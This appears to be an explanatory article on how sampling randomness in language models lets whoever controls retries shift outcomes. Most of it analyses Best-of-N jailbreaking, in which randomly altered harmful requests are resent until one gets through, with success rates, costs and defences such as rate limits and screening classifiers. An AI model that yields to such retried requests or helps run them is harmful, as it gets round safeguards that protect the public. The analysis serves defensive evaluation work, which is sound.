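# Sampling randomness in language models and the power of whoever controls the retries

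## How a model's output is drawn and what further draws are worth

A large language model takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word, part of a word, or punctuation mark. Sampling software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and feeds the longer text back to the model, repeating this until the output is complete. One complete output for one input is a *draw*. A further draw for the same or a slightly changed input is a *retry*, and it will usually differ from the first even though the model has not changed.

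So anyone who can draw again and choose which draw counts can change the result without changing the model. An attacker wants something the model normally refuses to give, needs only one lapse, and can discard the refusals. An evaluator, who runs a model on a test and reports a score, may want a high score (or a low one for a rival's model) and can run the test several times before choosing what to publish. An operator, who runs the model and delivers its outputs to others, can make several draws in private and deliver the one it prefers. That preference may be harmless, as when it picks code that passes its tests, or it may be for an answer that favours the operator's own product. Keeping some draws and discarding others without saying so is *hidden selection*.

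Retries are easier for outsiders to detect in some of these cases than in others. An attacker usually works through the same interface as any customer, so the operator can count the retries. Outsiders can't count the runs an evaluator made privately, and a user who receives one answer from an operator can't see any that the operator discarded.

### From scores to a token

For each token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands, the model computes a raw score called a logit. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case with only four candidates. A customer-support agent is about to act on a refund dispute, and the logits are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. The softmax function turns logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

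$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The divisor $T$ is the temperature. Low values concentrate probability on the leading token and high values spread it out, as the same four logits show:

| Next action | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask a clarifying question | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
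| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Temperature never brings a probability down to zero, so even unlikely tokens become a problem over a long text. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) supposes that implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. Over 500 tokens, the chance of drawing at least one of them is $1 - 0.97^{500}$, which is practically 1, and every later token builds on the mistake. Filters reduce this risk by removing low-probability tokens before the draw. Top-k filtering keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p filtering keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, so it keeps fewer tokens when the model is confident and more when it is not. After either filter, the software rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. In the toy case at temperature 1, top-k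 with $k = 2$ leaves only looking up (now 0.759) and escalating (0.241).

The order of these steps is a convention, and it can determine whether a token can be drawn at all. Aboulalaâ gives the usual order as temperature, then top-k, then top-p. The algorithm in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) filters first and applies temperature afterwards. In the toy case, with temperature 2 and top-p of 0.8, applying temperature first gives the two leading tokens a combined probability of only 0.708, so the clarifying question stays in. If the filter comes first, their combined probability is 0.839 and the clarifying question is removed. Anyone checking an output later has to know which order the operator used.

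### The random pick and the seed

The last step is to pick one token according to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, cut into pieces whose lengths are the tokens' probabilities. In the toy example at temperature 1, the cuts are at 0.637, 0.839 and 0.981, so a dart that lands at 0.70 hits the second piece and selects the token that escalates the case.

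Most current inference engines get the same probabilities by another route, the Gumbel-max method. The software draws an independent random number $U_i$ between 0 and 1 for every token, converts it to "Gumbel noise", adds the noise to the scaled logit, and takes the largest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \left(\frac{z_i}{T} + G_i\right), \qquad G_i = -\log(-\log U_i)$$

A short proof shows that this reproduces the softmax. Let $s_i = z_i/T$ and $S = \sum_j e^{s_j}$. The total for token $i$ stays below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{s_i - x})$. Multiplying the density of that total at $x$ by the probability that every other total lies below $x$ gives $e^{s_i - x}\exp(-S e^{-x})$, which integrates over all $x$ to $e^{s_i}/S$, the softmax probability. Engineers like the method because it suits graphics processors. *FlashSampling* (Ruiz, Qin and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the software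 needs only the position of the largest total and never has to compute the probabilities.

Suppose the four random numbers in the toy case are 0.30, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.90. The noise terms are then −0.19, 1.50, 0.37 and 2.25, and the totals at temperature 1 are 2.31, 2.85, 1.37 and 1.25. Escalating has the highest total, so the agent escalates the case, even though looking up the order was three times as likely. At temperature 0.5, the same four random numbers would have led the agent to look up the order, with a total of 4.81 against 4.20 for escalating.

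A pseudorandom generator computes these random numbers from a starting number, the *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Hydari and Iqbal explain that if two copies of a model get the same input, settings and seed, and compute exactly the same logits, they pick the same first token. Their input for the second token is then also the same, and so on to the end of the text. The serving engine SGLang accepts a seed with each request, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (2026) reports that in another engine, vLLM, one routine that checks draft tokens computes its random numbers from the request's seed and the token's position.

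Aboulalaâ points out that the dart carries no information about language, since the modelling is finished before anyone throws it. But the dart still determines which of the many possible texts appears. If each of ten successive tokens had a favourite as strong as the toy example's at temperature 1, the chance of getting the favourite all ten times would be about 1.1%. Almost every draw therefore departs from the most likely token somewhere, and the seed determines where. Anyone who is allowed to try several seeds and see the results before picking one is choosing the output rather than leaving it to chance. With an agent, they are also choosing what it does, because one different token can turn an order lookup into an escalation, and everything afterwards follows from that different action.

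### Why temperature 0 does not fix the output

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so implementations treat the setting as a special case and take the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. This requires no seed, and in theory the same input always gives the same output.

In practice, a model often gives different outputs to the same prompt even at temperature 0. In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, asked the open model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York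 City". Because so few outputs diverged there, most of the variety must have come from later splits.

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of significant digits, so the order of addition can change the result. With three digits, adding 4 to 1230 gives 1234, which rounds back to 1230, and adding another 4 does the same. Adding the two 4s together first gives a total of 1238, which rounds to 1240. A model's logits are computed from very many such sums. A difference in the last digit usually has no effect, but if the two highest logits are almost equal, it can swap their order, and the texts diverge from that token on.

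The order of addition can change between two identical requests because servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the low-level routines choose how to split up their sums according to the size of the batch. That size depends on how busy the server is at that moment, which no single user controls or sees. Thinking Machines and *LLM-42* (2026) both describe this mechanism. Thinking Machines rejects the popular explanation that a graphics processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable sequence, because the same matrix multiplication, repeated on the same data, gives bit-for-bit the same result, and the computations in a model's forward pass generally behave this way. When Thinking Machines swapped in routines whose order of addition does not depend on the batch, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

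Greedy decoding is still not reliably reproducible in ordinary serving, and in November 2026 *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) described practitioners as wrongly assuming that it is. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that the problem also occurs above temperature 0, because the rounding slightly shifts every token's probability. A fixed seed produces the same random number, but the range of numbers assigned to each token moves slightly, so the same number occasionally selects a different token.

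For agents, the effect is large enough to change test scores. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. Even at temperature 0, the share of tasks solved varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points for the agents they discuss in detail. One agent's scores varied more at temperature 0 than at its usual setting. Some of this variation may come from the environment, such as tools timing out, rather than from the model's arithmetic. Greedy decoding can also reduce performance. An agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. An operator who wants good answers therefore has a legitimate reason to keep the randomness, which also preserves the opportunity to redraw.

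### The chance of at least one success

How much is that opportunity worth? Let "success" stand for whatever the person drawing wants, whether a lapse in the model's refusals, a solved task or an answer with a certain slant, and let each draw succeed with probability $p$. A single draw fails with probability $1 - p$. If the draws are independent, all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, and so

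$$P(\text{at least one success in } n \text{ draws}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Success rate per draw | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% |
| 10% | 10% | 65.1% | 99.997% | practically 100% |

While $np$ is small, the chance of at least one success in $n$ draws is close to $np$, so ten times as many draws give about ten times the chance. At $n = 1/p$ the chance reaches about 63%. A 95% chance takes roughly $3/p$ draws, or 2,995 at a success rate of 0.1%. A model that refuses a harmful request 999 times in 1,000 is nearly safe against someone who asks once, but it will more likely than not comply at least once if someone asks 1,000 times.

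The formula applies only if someone can recognise a success. An attacker can often do this by reading the output, and an operator who wants a favourable answer certainly can. Someone who wants a correct proof but cannot check proofs gets much less out of the 1,000 draws, because they cannot pick out the correct one.

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

The $p$ in the formula applies to one task or one harmful request. Most published figures are averages over many tasks or requests, and using such an average as $p$ overstates the result, sometimes greatly.

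A model that solves an easy task in 19.9% of draws and a hard one in 0.1% has an average success rate of 10% across the two tasks.

| Draws per task | Formula applied to the average | Easy task | Hard task | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 19.9% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 89.1% | 1.0% | 45.1% |
| 100 | 99.997% | practically 100% | 9.5% | 54.8% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 63.2% | 81.6% |

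After 100 draws, the easy task is almost certain to have been solved, so any further rise in the average success rate depends on the hard task. Raising the average to 99% takes about 3,900 draws per task, but applying the formula to the average single-draw success rate predicts only 44.

The error always has the same sign. The failure probability $(1-p)^n$ curves upward as a function of $p$ for any $n$ above 1, so by Jensen's inequality its average over tasks is at least as large as its value at the average $p$. The two are equal only when every task has the same success rate.

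Real benchmarks show gaps of this size. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' set-ups, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average single attempt. If every task had that success rate, the agent would solve 87.9% of them at least once in five attempts and about 0.5% all five times. The measured figures were 52.9% and 15.5%. Both differences reflect the spread of difficulty, since a good part of the benchmark consists of tasks the agent almost always or almost never solves.

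*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) tested both halves of the argument on data from many more attempts. The data came from a family of small models attempting 128 mathematics problems, and from several commercial and open models given 159 harmful requests under Best-of-N jailbreaking, an attack that resubmits a request in altered forms until one gets through. For each problem or request, the chance of still having no success fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula requires. For most models, the average over problems improved far more slowly, following a power law. The paper proves that both patterns can hold together if enough problems have success rates close to zero. The chance of having no success still falls exponentially on each problem, but after any number of attempts there are harder problems on which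 it has barely fallen, and these slow the average. Llama 3 8B was an exception because it had too few requests with success rates that low. Every request got through within the permitted number of attempts, and the model's average rose faster than any power law.

An average success rate overstates how many *different* requests will eventually succeed if an attacker keeps retrying. But an attacker who cares about only one request will do much better than the average if that request happens to be easy.

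### The best of several scores

Often there is no line between success and failure, only a number: a benchmark result, or a rating of how good an answer is. Whoever keeps the best of $m$ scores gains according to how far the largest of $m$ random values tends to lie above the mean. For normally distributed scores there is no simple closed formula, but the integral is easy to evaluate by computer:

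$$e_m = m\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. The expected best score is the mean plus $e_m$ standard deviations. The lookup table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* has these values:

| Scores to choose from | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

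John D. Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) puts the expected distance between the lowest and highest of 100 values at 5.015 standard deviations, and half of that is again 2.51.

The gain from picking the best score shrinks quickly as more scores are added. A second score adds more than half a standard deviation, while going from 10 scores to 100 adds less than one. For large $m$, the gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln m}$, which is also an upper bound. Hidden selection among scores therefore gets most of its benefit from the first few runs, which take little effort and are easy to leave out of a report. For an attacker seeking a rare lapse, however, each extra draw is worth about as much as the one before until success becomes likely.

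Bjarnason and colleagues' ten-run experiments allow a rough check. One agent, Qwen3-32B at temperature 0.6, averaged 23.9% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a normal curve predicts that the best of ten runs would score near 26.1%. The actual best was 26.4%. For DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1 in the smaller of the two set-ups, the prediction is 32.9% and the actual best was 32.4%. The normal curve is a fair approximation for a score averaged over 500 tasks, but it is less accurate for ratings of single answers. If those ratings have a ceiling, the best of many gains less than the table shows. If there are a few outstanding outliers, it may gain more.

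### Independent and correlated draws

This arithmetic assumes independent draws. For a fixed model and input, draws are independent if each uses fresh random numbers. They stay independent if the attacker also makes small random changes to the wording, provided the attacker picks the changes afresh each time without regard to earlier results. In that case, $p$ is the average success rate over the possible wordings.

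Retries are not always independent draws. A retry with the same seed, on a system that computes the same logits, gives the same output, so 1,000 such retries are worth one draw. Greedy retries on an ordinary server come close to this. Thinking Machines' 1,000 outputs were not all identical, but they all began with the same 102 tokens, so a model that had begun with a refusal would very likely have refused all 1,000 times. A retry inside the same conversation has the earlier refusal in its input, which raises or lowers $p$ for the next attempt.

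Draws can also be correlated for someone who doesn't know how hard the task is. Suppose someone faces one of the two tasks from the earlier example, without knowing which. The first draw has a 10% chance of success. After ten failures, the probability that the task is the hard one is about 90%, and the eleventh draw's chance of success has fallen to 2.1%. The draws are still independent given the task, but they are correlated for the person making them, because each failure makes the hard task more likely. The same applies to anyone who plans a budget of retries from an average success rate.

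Suppose every pair of the $m$ scores has the same correlation $\rho$, between 0 and 1. Each score is then the sum of a part shared by all $m$ and a part of its own, whose standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times that of the whole score. Selection can use only the differences between candidates, so the expected gain from taking the best score shrinks to $\sqrt{1-\rho}\,e_m$ standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.5, the best of 10 is on average 1.09 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.54, and the best of 100 is 1.77 above instead of 2.51. If ten answers all repeat the same mistake, an operator can choose the best-written one but cannot avoid the mistake by choosing among them.

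## Repeating a refused request until it succeeds

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. In the crudest kind, the attacker resends a refused request, which requires no insight into the model. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to systematically measure how well this works.

In their procedure, a program makes small random changes to the form of a request, such as its capitalisation, while keeping it intelligible. It sends the altered request to the model and passes the output to a grader, in this case GPT-4o with a standard grading prompt. If the grader flags the output as harmful, the program stops. Otherwise it tries again with new random changes, which don't depend on earlier failures, up to a fixed limit.

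The researchers ran the loop on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They allowed up to 10,000 attempts per request for text and 7,200 for images and speech. They read every flagged output and removed the false positives. An output counted as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete.

### Success rates and cost

The measure is ASR@N, the share of requests on which the attack succeeds at least once in N attempts.

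| Model | Text, 100 attempts | Text, 10,000 attempts | Images, 7,200 attempts | Audio, 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 89% | 56% | 71% (Realtime version) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 78% | 33% | no audio input |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | roughly 11–15% | 50% | 25% | 59% |

When each request was sent once, unaltered, one of 159 (0.6%) succeeded on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none succeeded on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The attack succeeded on 52% of requests against a Llama model with "circuit breakers", a training method meant to interrupt harmful outputs as they form, and on 94% against a similar model without them.

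Of the requests that eventually succeeded on the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% succeeded within the first 100 attempts. Running the attack on GPT-4o with a limit of 100 attempts cost $9.

In the NeurIPS conference version, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) report the same main success rates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and add the reasoning model o1 to the systems the method defeats. A reply in the discussion thread *best of n jailbreaking* reports a 69.2% success rate against the smaller o1-mini after 3,000 attempts.

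Newer models have since replaced all of these. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested two much later ones, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, with six fixed ways of disguising a request's text. Out of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 on Fable 5 (0.04%). That is a large improvement, but each disguise was tried about once per request, so the figures are closer to ASR@1 than to ASR@10,000. If every request had a 0.17% chance of success per attempt, 1,000 independent attempts at one request would have an 82% chance of succeeding at least once. If the chances varied between requests, the average would be lower. Attacks in which a second model rewrites the request in response to refusals were far more effective. The strongest succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable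 5.

### Changing the request and redrawing the answer

Each attempt in the loop changes both the text of the request and the sampler's random numbers. To separate the two effects, Hughes and colleagues sent the same requests 500 times at temperature 1 without changing them. Compared with this plain repetition, adding random changes to the text raised the success rate for text requests 3.5 times on Gemini 1.5 Pro, to 24%; 22 times on GPT-4o, to 56%; and 3.5 times on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to 68%. These figures imply success rates of about 7%, 2.5% and 19% for plain repetition. The 2024 text may have swapped the GPT-4o and Sonnet results, since GPT-4o was ahead of Sonnet at both 100 and 10,000 attempts.

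Plain repetition does better on small open models. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, sampled Llama-3.1-8B 100 times at temperature 1 on each of 100 HarmBench requests. Of these requests, 52 succeeded at least once when repeated unchanged, and 89 did when random character changes were added. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that Llama 2-7B answered none of 50 requests harmfully when asked once. After 100 draws of each unchanged request, at the default temperature of the software they used, an informal reading put the success rate at about 42%.

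Hughes and colleagues found that repeating an unchanged request up to 500 times at temperature 0 raised the success rate very little, since nearly every attempt produced the same response. When the program also varied the request, switching from temperature 1 to 0 lowered the success rate of text attacks by only 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest drop. An attacker can therefore introduce randomness through the request even when the operator has turned off random sampling, because a change in capitalisation alters how the text is split into tokens, which shifts the logits and can lead even greedy decoding to a different response.

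An evaluator can also make fewer independent attempts than intended. Zhang and colleagues discovered that one of their own attacks had sent an identical prompt 100 times to a model at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, which only repeated the same attempt. No single output could have revealed the error. They now recommend reporting the number of distinct responses per request divided by the number of draws. This ratio was 0.97 or higher across the main results of their corrected experiments.

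### Whether a successful prompt works again

Hughes and colleagues sent each successful text prompt another 100 times at temperature 1. On average, these prompts produced a harmful answer 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24% on GPT-4o and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The mean over six models was about 29%, though the paper's summaries vary from "approximately 20%" in the introduction to 32% in a caption. At temperature 0 the mean was about 33%, and most prompts worked either nearly every time or hardly ever.

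A little algebra helps in reading these numbers. Let each possible variant of a request have its own success rate $p$. A search that tries variants at random is more likely to stop at one with a high $p$, in proportion to $p$ itself. The variant it stops at will therefore succeed again with an average probability of

$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]}$$

which is at least $E[p]$, the success rate of a fresh variant. Suppose 1% of variants work 30% of the time and the rest never work. A fresh attempt then succeeds 0.3% of the time. The prompt that the search turns up succeeds 30% of the time, a hundred times as often, and still fails on most tries.

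Someone who reports a jailbreak found by repeating a refused prompt has shown that the model produced a harmful output at least once. That is enough for an attacker who wanted only that output. A prompt that works 30% of the time is a mediocre reusable tool, though ten tries with it will produce at least one success 97% of the time. How often the prompt works matters most to the operator who receives the report. An operator who checks the same prompt by sending it once will see a refusal 70% of the time and may wrongly dismiss the report. An operator testing a fix needs to see nine refusals in a row, because a prompt that still worked 30% of the time would have at least a 95% chance of succeeding once or more in nine tries. For a prompt that worked 15% of the time, the same test takes 19 refusals.

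Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, propose a much stricter standard, under which a jailbreak counts only if all ten of ten evaluations rate it harmful. Measured success fell by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single evaluation. The drop disappeared when the researchers set the grader's temperature to 0, and they attribute all of it to the grader's randomness, so it doesn't prove that jailbreaks are flukes. A grader that flags a borderline output 90% of the time will flag it ten times out of ten only 35% of the time. The standard is also wrong for estimating danger, because an attacker needs only one success.

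### How an imperfect grader distorts the search

Grading errors accumulate over retries, just as the model's lapses do. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, with independent errors. With 50 attempts per request, 39.5% of requests will have at least one false success, even if the model never lapses.

Stopping at the first flagged output adds a second error, in the opposite direction. Suppose the model lapses with probability $p$ per draw, and the grader flags every lapse but also a fraction $f$ of harmless outputs. Each draw then stops the search with probability $q = p + f(1-p)$, and the output that stops it is a real lapse with probability $p/q$, no matter how long the search has run. With $p = 0.1\%$ and $f = 1\%$, only 9.1% of the searches that stop have found a real lapse, and the rest have stopped too early because of a harmless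 output.

| Attempts allowed | Success according to the grader | Success left after human review | Success if the search ignored false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 66.9% | 6.1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 9.1% | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 9.1% | 99.995% |

The raw figure is far too high. The reviewed figure is too low at large budgets because the search stops at a false alarm, whereas a real attacker would notice the useless output and keep trying. Hughes and colleagues found that success on Claude 3 Opus and a Llama 3 model levelled off at high attempt counts, which they attributed to reclassified false alarms rather than a real limit of the attack. They had added extra stopping rules to make these early exits rarer, but the only complete fix is to resume the search after each false alarm.

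Real graders differ by more than this example suggests. In the same repeated-request experiment with Llama 2-7B, Nguyen and colleagues measured a success rate of 100% using a check for refusal phrases, 80% using a trained classifier and 50% using a language model with a detailed scoring guide. Their informal figure was 42%. Some of the responses counted as successes were incoherent text that contained no refusal.

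Graders can also give identical answers different labels. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found that this happened for 9 of the 154 prompts to which Qwen 2.5 7B had given five byte-identical answers. Franco sent every apparent success to five other models and kept only those that at least four judged harmful. Between 15.5% and 93.8% passed this check, depending on the attack and target. The second stage removes false alarms, but it can't recover harmful outputs that the first grader missed.

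The measured success rate also depends on how strictly the grader defines success. With one defence in place, Zhang and colleagues got Llama-3.1-8B to comply with 67 of 100 requests by their ordinary criterion, but with only 24 when they required specific, operationally useful detail.

### Limiting attempts and recognising repeats

The most direct defence is to limit how many times someone can ask. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cutting the limit from 10,000 attempts to 100 lowers the success rate from 78% to 41%. Reducing it further would require a limit low enough to annoy ordinary users, because the easiest requests succeed almost at once. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each, across several temperatures. When a model complied with a request at least once, the median expected number of attempts to the first compliance was 2. This happened in only 454 of the 3,504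 pairs of request and model, and 20 attempts are too few to reveal rarer lapses, so the median describes the requests each model was worst at refusing, not the typical request. Franco found similar results on newer models, where the first round of rewriting produced more successes than any later round.

Attackers with a limited number of attempts can also succeed more often by combining methods. When Hughes and colleagues added a second published attack to their own, they reached a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 274 attempts instead of about 6,000.

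A limit per request also requires the operator to recognise when two messages make the same request. Zhang and colleagues tried standardising each message's characters, letter case and spacing so that altered copies would become identical, but all 100 versions of each request remained distinct. A system that compares meaning rather than spelling should do better, but it would have to allow legitimate users to rephrase a question several times. Someone with many accounts can spread the attempts across them, and someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware faces no limit.

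### Screening requests and outputs

A separate model can inspect each request before the main model sees it. In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had a small Llama model read each prompt 25 times and blocked the prompt if the model judged it dangerous in more than a third of the readings. This stopped all 1,045 successful prompts that Hughes and colleagues had released and 99.8% of 1,000 more that had jailbroken Llama-3-8B. It wrongly blocked one of 250 ordinary prompts.

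These results are excellent, but the test prompts came from searches against an unscreened model. An attacker facing the screen would search for prompts that get past both the screen and the model, and a rate of two in a thousand is high enough for a search to find them. Armstrong and colleagues expect the attack to become about 500 times harder, with success still growing at the same rate as attempts increase. On that estimate, an attack that took 100 attempts and $9 on GPT-4o would take 50,000 attempts and, at the same price per attempt, about $4,500, which would deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded one.

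Zhang and colleagues tested a screen against repeated attempts by placing LlamaGuard-3-8B, a classifier for harmful requests, in front of Llama-3.1-8B. After 100 draws, unchanged requests had succeeded in 5 of 100 cases, randomly altered ones in 16 and reworded ones in 52. A fixed classifier classifies the same text the same way every time, so repeating a blocked request gains nothing, but it evaluates each altered version anew.

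The same experiments show why the share of blocked draws is a poor guide to safety. On Gemma-2-9B, a defence called SAGE blocked 99.8% of draws and LlamaGuard blocked 95.6%, yet at least one draw got through for 12 of 100 requests under SAGE and 10 of 100 under LlamaGuard. SAGE let through only about 20 draws in 10,000, but they were spread over many requests.

Checking the output helps because a useful answer has to contain the harmful content, however the attacker disguises the request. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) pairs a classifier for inputs with one that reads the output as the model generates it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) judges the output together with the conversation that led to it, because an attacker can ask for an answer in a disguised form that looks harmless on its own. It starts with a check that takes little compute and uses a more compute-intensive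 one only for flagged content. These systems target universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that work across many requests, so their results don't translate directly into a success rate per thousand retries. A weak output check isn't enough. When Zhang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B review its own answers in a second step, 88 of 100 requests still succeeded within 100 draws, against 96 with no defence.

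### Lower temperature and a fixed safety verdict

Lowering the temperature makes refusals more consistent. In Larsen's experiments, the share of requests whose label changed between seeds fell from 19.4% at temperature 1 to 7.8% at temperature 0, and some of the remaining changes were grading noise. Hughes and colleagues found that lowering the temperature helps less against attackers who vary the request.

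The setting matters far more for some defences than for others. SAGE asks the model to assess a request and answer it in a single output, so every retry redraws the safety decision along with the answer. A defence called SelfDefend puts the question to a separate model that always runs at temperature 0. Zhang and colleagues attacked both with one fixed reformulation of each request, 100 draws at a time, and counted how many of 100 requests succeeded when the target ran at temperature 1 and at 0:

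| Target model | No defence | SAGE | SelfDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

Much of SAGE's weakness came from letting the attacker get a new verdict by repeating the request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that operators should separate screening from answering and make the screen deterministic. Their figures only partly support this, since SAGE let through fewer requests than SelfDefend on Gemma and Qwen even at temperature 1. They also did not measure how much delay a separate check adds or how many requests it wrongly refuses.

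Further training can make lapses less likely, and unlike a screen, it stays with the model when someone downloads it. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that cut the attack's success rate after 7,200 attempts from 98% to 14% on Llama2-7B and from 82% to 12% on Gemma2-2B. Two competing training methods did slightly better on Gemma2-2B, at 8% and 10%. The test used small models and the original attack with its original settings, so it doesn't show how well the training would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

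## Predicting success over many attempts from a few

Measuring an attack's success rate at 10,000 attempts can mean sending 10,000 versions of a request and grading every output, for each request in the test. A developer would rather test 100 attempts and calculate the rest. Hughes and colleagues tried a shortcut of this kind, using a curve that fitted most of their results well:

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N) \approx aN^{-b}$$

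This is a power law, so it plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The slope $b$ was similar for many models, while $a$ varied widely. With $b = 0.3$, for example, ten times as many attempts halve the left-hand side. An attack that succeeded on 30% of requests after 100 attempts would succeed on about 55% after 1,000 and 74% after 10,000.

The researchers fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the results of the full runs, which were seven to ten times as long. The predictions missed by 4.6 percentage points on average (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for speech). The predictions were consistently too low for models with a high final success rate, so the models that were easiest to break looked safer than they were.

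### Why the hardest requests set the slope

The power law describes the average over many requests, not any single request, and its slope depends on how many requests are nearly impossible.

After $N$ attempts, almost every request with a success rate well above $1/N$ has succeeded, and almost every request with a rate well below $1/N$ has not. The share still holding out is therefore roughly the share of requests with a success rate below $1/N$. If that share shrinks as a power of $1/N$, so does the average failure rate. Schaeffer and colleagues make this exact. Suppose the density of success rates near zero behaves like $Cp^{b-1}$. Then for large $N$

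$$1 - \text{ASR@}N \approx \int_0^\infty e^{-Np}\,C\,p^{b-1}\,dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. Once ASR is close to 1, $-\log(\text{ASR})$ and $1 - \text{ASR}$ are almost equal, so this is the curve that Hughes and colleagues fitted. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: an average that follows a power law must come from a density of this shape. A small $b$ means that many requests have success rates close to zero, and progress is slow.

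A forecast therefore depends most on requests that rarely succeed, and a small test reveals little about their success rates. A request that fails 100 times in a row might have a success rate of 0.001%, or it might have a rate of 1%, which would still produce 100 straight failures 37% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues count the requests whose success rates are too low for the test to measure, then fit a distribution that puts the right share of requests in that range. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of that of a straight-line fit.

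They suspect that the power law arises partly because benchmark designers deliberately include problems of varying difficulty. If so, $b$ depends on the test set as well as the model, and a developer can't apply a value measured on one set of requests to another.

### Estimating the spread from 100 attempts

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this idea into an estimator called SABER. The user fixes an attack, a target model and a grader, makes $n$ attempts at each of $K$ requests, and records the number of successes $k_i$ for each request. SABER assumes that the requests' success rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The probability of seeing $k$ successes in $n$ attempts at a randomly chosen request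 is then

$$\Pr(k) = \binom{n}{k}\frac{B(k+\alpha,\; n-k+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. The software picks the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed counts most likely. Near zero, the Beta density behaves like $p^{\alpha-1}$, so $\alpha$ plays the part of $b$, and for large $N$

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

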